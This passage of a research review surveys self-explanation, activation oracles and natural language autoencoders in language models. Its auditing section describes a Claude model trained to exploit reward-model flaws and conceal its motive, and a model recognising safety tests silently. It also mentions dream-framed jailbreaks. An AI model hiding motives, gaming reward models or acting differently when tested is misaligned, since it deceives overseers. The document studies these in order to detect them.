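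Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 features they had left out of training, and scored the descriptions in two ways. They used another language model to rate how well each description agreed with the Neuronpedia label. They also used a "simulator" model to predict, from the description, how strongly the feature would respond to each word of a text, and scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. They used the same simulator to score descriptions of whole activations, which no explainer had been trained on. All scores are out of 100.

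| Source of description | Agreement with label | Simulator score, features | Simulator score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion trained in advance | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion started at random | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
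| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Neuronpedia label | 100 | 43.3 | – |

Training greatly improved descriptions of features. The trained copy did better than looking up the most similar training feature, so it had learned more than a list of labels. Its advantage over Qwen3-8B was small on features and large on whole activations, where even the untrained Llama beat Qwen. The untrained model's scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers inserted each direction at five strengths and kept the best description.

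The copy also needed much less training data. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8 per cent of the total, it reached 71 per cent of its final score for agreement with the labels, while Qwen3-8B reached 35 per cent of its own, lower final score. On whole activations, the figures were 89 and 46 per cent. With this little data, the copy's scores were close to or above the lookup method's scores with all the data. This is the paper's most practical result because good labels are expensive, though 0.8 per cent is still about 32,000 labels.

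### Swapping activations and removing hints

Activation patching, like interchange intervention training, copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Given the text "Paris is the capital of", the target model answers "France". The researchers also run it on "Rome is the capital of" and save its average activation for "Rome" over a block of layers. They then rerun the Paris text, replacing the activations for "Paris" in those layers with the saved average. If the answer changes to "Italy", the replaced activations mattered to the answer. If it remains "France", the model can get the answer without them.

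The explainer receives the Paris sentence, the position and layers of the swap, and the saved activation, which again takes the place of a word. It has to predict whether the answer will change and what it will be, and both parts must be right for an exact match. About half the swaps in the data changed the answer, so an explainer could not do well by always predicting no change.

Input ablation removes part of the input and runs the target again. Here, that part was a hint attached to a multiple-choice question, as in the hint test. If the target answers B with the hint and C without it, the explainer should predict that removing the hint would change the answer to C.

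| Target | Explainer | Exact match, patching | Exact match, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, so the result doesn't depend on one of them being a better explainer in general. The models could do little without training. Untrained Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, when it actually did so in about half.

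The patching scores depend surprisingly little on the saved activation. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without showing it that activation, it predicted 59.9 per cent of the outcomes exactly, more than Llama-3.1-8B did with the activation. Much of the score must therefore come from the sentence and the location of the swap. An explainer can apparently learn that a swap at a certain word and depth usually changes the answer, without working out what the swapped activation contains.

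### Two models trained on one model's behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared a model with another model trained on the same examples. The questions were about the first model's outputs rather than its activations. For example, suppose a model continues the text "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it what the second character of its response to that text would be. The right answer is "u", and the model has to give it without writing out any reasoning.

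The researchers fine-tuned one model, M1, on 30,000 questions of this kind about its own behaviour. They fine-tuned a second model, M2, on the same number and mix of questions about M1's behaviour. Both then answered questions about how M1 would respond to types of text not in the training data. If M1 had learned about itself only from the examples, M2 should have done about as well.

Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 per cent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 per cent. More data hardly improved GPT-4o's predictions of Llama, which levelled off at 35.2 per cent accuracy. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage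 points when predicting itself.

Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour to see whether its predictions about itself would change too. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

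A proposed explanation is that the models simulate themselves. When asked for the second character of its output, a model may first compute "Fuji" internally, as it would if it were continuing the text, and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed at questions about long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a model can't compose a whole story internally before producing its first word.

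The models had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent. This seems to conflict with the large self-advantage that Li and colleagues found with hints. One possible reason is that their explainers also had to name the answer the target would give without the hint. A copy of the target can find this answer by working on the question itself, while a different model has to guess which mistakes the target would make. This explanation is still a guess, because the two experiments also used different models and questions.

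*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar advantage in models without special training. It measured how much an explanation of a model's answer helped other models predict that model's behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than those from models in other families that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Part of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models also showed the advantage, and they don't write any reasoning beforehand.

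### Is this introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models explain their own activations better than other models can, but argue that this follows from how networks are built. A copy of the target model can use the target's activations directly because both models compute with the same kind of activations. Another model first has to learn how the target's activations correspond to its own. On this account, the advantage requires no self-knowledge, just as a person needs none to read a colleague's notes in a shorthand they both use.

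On one view, introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and "second-order computation", in which the model represents something about its own internal states. A model that rates the mood of a film review also uses its own activations, but people wouldn't ordinarily call this introspection. Self-simulation doesn't qualify either, because although it gives the model information that an outsider lacks, the model gets that information by doing the task, not by observing itself do it.

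The feature results support this objection. Llama-3-8B is closely related to the target, not a copy of it, yet it described the target's features just as well. Its activations were 97 per cent similar to the target's by one measure, compared with 85 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 21 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B and about zero for Qwen3-8B. When the explainers described whole activations, their scores followed nearly the same order. Training the conversion step in advance brought the 70B model's activations closer to the target's and raised its score on this task from 12.6 to 33.8. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that more similar activations lead to better explanations.

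When the target was Gemma-2-9B, the copy scored 43.5 for agreement with the labels, while Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a version trained further to follow instructions, scored 57.1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Being the same model evidently mattered less here than having similar activations and following instructions well.

The hint results are harder to explain this way. The explainer receives only text, so it has no activations from another model to translate, yet Qwen3-8B beat Llama-3.1-8B by 25 percentage points. Self-simulation is a more likely cause, but other differences between the models could also explain the gap. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training data may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, without any introspection.

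A fairer comparison would use an outside model almost identical to the one it explains. Guo and colleagues ran this test with the hint task. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to explain itself, then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the first copy's behaviour and explanations. The first copy explained its own behaviour correctly about 88 per cent of the time, and the fresh copy explained the first copy's behaviour correctly 78.5 per cent of the time. So a model can explain its own behaviour better than a nearly identical model can. As in their other experiments, the fresh copy's explanations fitted its own behaviour best, as one would expect if each model were reporting what it would do itself.

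Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the best-controlled positive result. Plunkett's team fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose between products such as condos or refrigerators for 100 imaginary people. Each person had random preferences about five attributes, but the training data included only the choices. When the model was asked how much weight it gave each attribute, its answers correlated with its actual choices at 0.54. Training it to report these weights accurately raised the correlation to 0.74 for people not included in that training. Because the preferences were random, the model could not have guessed them from common sense, but it might have stored a description of them during training instead of observing its own decisions.

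For someone who wants accurate explanations, it may not matter whether a model introspects. Li and colleagues claim only that models can learn to explain themselves more accurately than other models can explain them, and this claim would hold even if the advantage came from shared activations. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a later benchmark, measures how well models predict themselves without settling where that ability comes from. Song and colleagues' stricter definition of introspection requires an advantage over any outsider with the same computing power. That requirement arguably isn't met, because anyone with a copy of the weights can train the same explainer.

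### The copy is no longer the original

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the explainer but not the target. Guo and colleagues measured this change in a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only to explain the effect of hints. The copy gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, in about 54 per cent of cases. Adding their penalty on changed behaviour raised this to about 86 per cent.

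A developer could therefore use the trained copy in two ways. They could keep the original in service and ask the copy about it, as Li and colleagues do. The original then performs exactly as before, but the explanations come from a different system, which may gradually start describing itself instead. Or they could put the copy into service, so that the system explains its own behaviour. Users could then ask about a decision in an ordinary chat, but the developer would need to check that the changed base system still worked properly.

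Guo and colleagues found some evidence that behaviour and explanation are connected inside the copy. They patched activations from one hint question into another and measured the effect on the copy's answer and explanation. Patches that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same way, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a copy trained without the penalty on changed behaviour. This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement alone, although the researchers changed activations and did not edit the explanation.

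### Limits set by the training answers

The method does well on minimal interference if the original model stays in service. The explanations are in plain English, so they are grounded for anyone who knows the subject. Flexibility is more limited, because each new type of question needs its own procedure and training data, and the answers about patches and hints follow a fixed template. Software supplies the labels, which helps scalability, but each new target needs its own explainer. Explaining a very large model therefore means fine-tuning another very large model. Li and colleagues tested targets with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

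Asking the explainer is also of little use for some questions. Removing a hint and running the target again takes about as much computation as questioning a copy of the same size, and it gives the actual result instead of a prediction that is wrong 17 per cent of the time. Binder and colleagues make the same point about their own tasks. The explainer is more useful for describing features, because the usual method requires searching a large amount of text for passages that activate a feature and having a language model read them.

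Whether a correct explanation is faithful depends on how the reference answers were produced. Patching and ablation intervene on the target model, so a correct prediction of their results states a causal fact about it. A feature label is weaker evidence because it comes from a language model's reading of some examples. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that received the lowest possible score for agreement with the label. In 43.5 per cent of these cases the label was wrong or vague, and in 11 per cent the judge scoring the description made a mistake. Another 18 per cent involved features that are hard to describe because they are rarely active. Only about 27 per cent were clear errors by the explainer.

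In one case, a feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its label described technical terms about computation, while the explainer described phrases that compare or contrast ideas. An explainer can evidently do better than a faulty label, probably because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples. The simulator scores also fit this, since the copy's descriptions scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned from (45.1 against 43.3). But the explainer would still learn systematic errors, such as missing a certain kind of pattern that the labelling model always missed.

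Barez and colleagues recommend checking a model's self-reports against interventions and other interpretability methods, and asking the same question in different words. They also cite research in which models did well on standard tests of activation descriptions without access to the target's activations, and a later study that found no evidence that tools that read activations help predict behaviour. Li and colleagues also advise against relying on trained explanations alone when the stakes are high. Even a perfect feature description would be incomplete, because it covers when a feature is active but not how the feature affects the target's output.

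## Natural language autoencoders: describing activations in text

Li and colleagues trained their explainers on answers produced by interpretability procedures. Two methods published in December 2025 used largely ordinary text for training instead. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in a few short paragraphs without being given a question. During training, the reward for a description increases with how well a second model can reconstruct the activation from it.

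NLAs have helped auditors uncover a hidden motive that other tools missed. But most of the specific details in their descriptions are false, and training NLAs to reconstruct activations better has not fixed this.

### Activation oracles and Predictive Concept Decoders

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about the activations of another model, the target. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the target. An oracle's prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first two question marks stands for an activation saved while the target read a film review. Software scales each saved activation *v* to the size of the oracle's own activation *h* at that position, then adds the two, which gives *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.

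The training data contained about a million examples of three tasks. The oracle answered questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone it had to adopt, and yes-or-no questions about a text. It also predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The last task needs no labels because any text contains the answers.

One of the four main tests used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models with secrets, but it named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and does not indicate when its answers are uncertain.

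*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts a concept bottleneck between the activations and the answer. At each token, an encoder scores 32,768 learned concepts and keeps the 16 highest-scoring ones. A decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target model, receives only these concepts and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to learn concepts that help answer many different questions.

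Most of the training signal comes from predicting text. Each passage, taken from the web, has three pieces of 16 tokens. The target model reads the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the second into concepts, and the decoder uses those concepts to predict the third. Further training teaches the decoder to answer questions.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting harmful instructions out of a model. For a trick that presented the request as part of a dream, they asked the decoder what the target was thinking about. It mentioned the harmful act 50 per cent of the time, and no other method reached 30 per cent. On a more complicated trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's score, so the 16 concepts must have left out something important.

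The bottleneck makes the decoder's answers easier to check. For example, Llama-3.1-8B often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what the model was considering apart from numbers, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 per cent of its answers, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected the same error by suppressing date-related activations, so this explanation has causal support. The decoder also attributed about half of the model's refusals of harmful requests to concerns about legal liability. A law-related concept was active in 48 of 50 refusals, but nobody suppressed it to see whether the refusals stopped, so it may have been active without causing them.

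### Faults in oracle training

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that activation oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong, and that they confidently invent details when pushed to be specific. Many apparent successes may come from text inversion, in which the oracle works out the text around the activation and answers from that, as anyone with the text could do.

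*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., June 2026) traced some of these faults to the training questions. Many concerned details of a long prompt that the activations probably did not contain, so the oracle could only guess, and training may have taught it to guess. The questions were also about the prompt rather than the target's own reasoning.

Bauer and colleagues had a language model write better questions. It split the target's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations. On a benchmark where guessing scores zero, this change alone raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310. With the other improvements, such as reading several layers at once, the score reached 0.435.

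The improved oracles still often invented things. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On a secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but it yielded an answer in only 19.4 per cent of cases.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Even with a reliable oracle, someone has to think of the right question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, doubt they would have known what to ask an oracle about this. Their NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for and found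 faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In an NLA, the compressed form is English text. The method uses two models, both of which start as copies of the target:

- The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description *z*.
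- The reconstructor reads only *z* and computes *r*(*z*), its estimate of *h*. It consists of the target's layers up to the one that *h* came from, plus a final step that adjusts the output.

The target itself does not change. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *r*(*z*)‖²

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where *h̄* is the average activation:

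FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Suppose guessing *h̄* every time gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary training on pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the reconstruction error is smaller. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

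Reinforcement learning can't begin with two copies of the target without further training, because a verbaliser that has never received an activation as a word writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, for which they gave Claude Opus 4.5 short pieces of text and asked it for the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each piece. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the style of the summaries, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

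*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a similar method, developed independently, with less encouraging early results. The descriptions were often plausible, but they were usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good accounts of the activation.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by editing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit, which suggests that the model has planned its rhyme.

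Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout this description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and subtracted one result from the other. This gave a direction Δ, which they added to the target's activation at the line break:

*h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the strength α was high enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on this model, though it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

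Adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave one. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Adding the resulting direction made odd answers much more common, although the edit changed only words about reward. The result is sensitive to the experiment's settings, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

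Both experiments resemble Roy and colleagues' test of causal faithfulness, because changing the content of an explanation changes the behaviour to match. However, the target never reads its description, so the researchers had to turn the edited text back into numbers and add them to the target's activations, much as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's plans.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the edited activation affected the choice of number, but question the researchers' conclusion that the description had captured the model's belief about its reward. The same result would follow if the activation represented the wording of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer.

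### Hidden motives and suspected tests

Anthropic also tried NLAs in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, and it exploited them in dozens of ways, such as adding chocolate to recipes. It had also learned to hide its motive. A second language model acted as the auditor and won if it found the common cause of the odd behaviour.

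*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that auditors with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the target's training data. Auditors without an NLA won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, received one containing chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that referred to known reward-model biases.

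This is a clear improvement, but most audits still failed. Auditors did not find significantly more odd behaviours with the NLA, and the explanations from an NLA at a later layer did not mention reward models. Auditors who could search the documents from the first stage of training did well without an NLA. The tool therefore seems most useful when auditors don't have the relevant data or don't know what to look for in it.

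The researchers also looked for signs that a model recognised a safety test without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any description referred to an evaluation. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 showed awareness in 16 per cent of responses on a test of destructive actions while coding, though its text never mentioned a test. The figure was 26 per cent on a well-known programming benchmark and under 1 per cent in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

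Nobody can directly check what the model took the situation to be, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed when it should. It tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing. This is good evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that the measure would change in the same way if the activations only registered that a prompt sounded artificial.

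NLAs can also reveal information that a model has but fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. It did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text with almost every wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so this advantage may disappear as models improve.

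### False claims that help reconstruction

The formula for *L* has no term for whether the text is true, and, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, it doesn't require the text to be readable either. Readability comes from the warm start and the penalty for drifting away from it. Some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text while FVE rose.

The researchers measured how often the descriptions were wrong about the text the target had been reading, which a judge can check. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64 per cent of claims about its general theme, 28 per cent of those about named people or things, and 24 per cent of those about specific details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real collection that the passage did not mention.

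A near miss of this kind can still help the reconstructor, because it points to roughly the right activation. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those on a related subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to identify which claims in a particular description were true. Repetition is a more practical guide, because claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

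In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, although training might be expected to remove them if true claims help reconstruction more. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation and bad writing both increased as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, they found that between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For a passage about a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA's description gave three different names, all wrong.

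These descriptions were still informative enough that a language model reading only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. The percentage of unsupported claims may also overstate the descriptions' errors, because a statement about what the target expects next could be right about the target without any support in the text, although this does not account for the singer's name.

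### Starting from false descriptions

A replication that Lek and colleagues cite tested how true the descriptions in an NLA's warm start need to be. The researchers used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm start. For the other's warm start, they told Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then trained both NLAs with the same reinforcement learning and had another Claude model judge whether each claim fitted the text.

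| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Final plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the usual one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made the second NLA's claims only slightly more plausible, and it made the usual NLA's claims less plausible.

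One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented the rest of the description. That word strongly affects the activation at that point. When the researchers did the warm start with only the final paragraph of each ordinary description, which covers the end of the text, the FVE still reached 0.67. The false claims may also have followed patterns that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

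Training did remove text that carried no information. In another run, the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start description, and it disappeared within the first 12 per cent of reinforcement learning. A constant sentence uses up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. Training may keep a false sentence that varies with the input, because the variation can help the reconstructor.

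The study used one small and fairly old model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic used, so its exact percentages may not apply to larger systems. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. This comparison also suggests that FVE is a poor guide to accuracy.

### What a good reconstruction shows

A high FVE shows that the text contains enough information to distinguish one activation from many others. Šekrst and Geld compare this to identifying an object without explaining it. Suppose a description makes two claims: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the second with the claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the FVE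 would change only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the new claim was true.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. If the verbaliser swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it rebuilds the activation, every rebuilt activation and every reconstruction score stays the same. But a person who reads "mouse" in the usual sense will think the description is about a mouse when it is about a rabbit.

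The proof shows that such a code is possible, but it doesn't establish that NLAs use one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which makes a private code unlikely in the Claude models. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in one of two open NLAs but concluded that these conventions did not explain its main failure.

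That failure appeared when readers had to choose between similar accounts. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account, then altered one or two claims to make false versions. Another language model tried to pick out the true account using only the NLA's description. On a scale where 0 means no better than with descriptions of other conversations and 100 means perfect, it scored 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 for Gemma-3-12B. When given the transcript instead, it scored between 92 and 100. Readers of the descriptions were much better at working out which conversation an account belonged to, so the descriptions did identify the activation.

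An NLA would be most valuable for questions that can't be answered from the transcript. Denamganaï tested one such question: whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could recover this information from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing also found that neither their improved NLAs nor longer training helped determine whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. The CHIVE experiments tested such counterfactual questions on everyday behaviour.

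Showing that a description is faithful therefore requires evidence from outside the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes, treating these as hypotheses, and testing them by other means. This worked in the Russian case, where they could inspect the training data, and in the odd-number experiment, where they could intervene. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest for hidden objectives and deception, which auditors most want to find. The criticism is fair, but a hypothesis that is hard to confirm can still be useful, since an auditor who has read about reward-model biases knows what to look for next.

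### Attempts to make the text more accurate

Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, as judged by a language model with access to the text. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Adding it only for the last 50 of 550 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere, except that the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the method does not directly reward accuracy about the model's reasoning.

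Results on all the paper's tests improved rapidly in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. If the original and rebuilt activations must both have length 1, the smallest average error any reconstructor can achieve for a description *z* is 2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖, where μ(*z*) is the average of all the activations that fit *z*. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of left and right is also zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser is not rewarded for this useful information.

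Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description and asks it to remove the blur. If the blurred copy is about equally close to "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose "right", so including that word earns a reward. On three open models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in false claims. It still doesn't reward truth directly, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may also reward unsupported wording.

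### Cost and the other criteria

NLAs do well on minimal interference because the target model stays frozen. Their descriptions are grounded because they are in ordinary English, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing gets worse as training continues. NLAs are flexible in that a description can cover anything words can express, but a user can't ask the verbaliser questions unless it is trained further to act as an oracle. Each description also covers only one activation at one layer, so it reveals little about how the model combines information from different places.

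Natural language autoencoders scale without human labelling, and the same procedure worked on models from 7 billion parameters up to Claude Opus 4.6, but they require a lot of computation. Each target model needs two more models of roughly its own size. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The trained verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. This helped detect invented facts that ran over a long passage, but it made a secret word harder to find because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply.

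## Testing explanations by editing the prompt: the CHIVE experiments

Editing a prompt can test an explanation of a language model's behaviour. If a misleading word in the prompt caused a mistake, changing the word should prevent the mistake. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). An AI agent looks for odd behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts, edits the prompts, and records which edits make the behaviour stop.

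The researchers used these records to test whether three tools that read activations help predict the effect of an edit, and found that none did. They also trained language models on the records. The models learned to predict the effects of edits to their own prompts, but training them to explain their behaviour in words gave mixed results.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

CHIVE's standard is counterfactual simulatability, which Kim and colleagues also used to score FAX's explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this standard to explanations in ordinary language. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

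GPT-4 failed in this way when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there rarely eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was factually correct but misleading about how GPT-4 would answer a similar question.

Chen and colleagues measure two properties of an explanation. Precision is the share of readers' predictions that are correct. If a reader uses an explanation to predict the answers to five related questions and gets four right, its precision is 80 per cent. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions the explanation covers, so "humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork".

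On yes-or-no questions, the precision of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations was about 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Explanations written before the answer were not much better than those written after it. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more precise.

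Readers can often predict a model's answer without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests whether people and language models predict better after reading an explanation than before. CHIVE's tests make a similar comparison.

### Large gains with hints, small gains without

To measure simulatability, researchers need altered inputs with known results. Hints are convenient because software can add a hint to thousands of questions and then remove it. But a method that works on hints may not work on other kinds of changes to the input.

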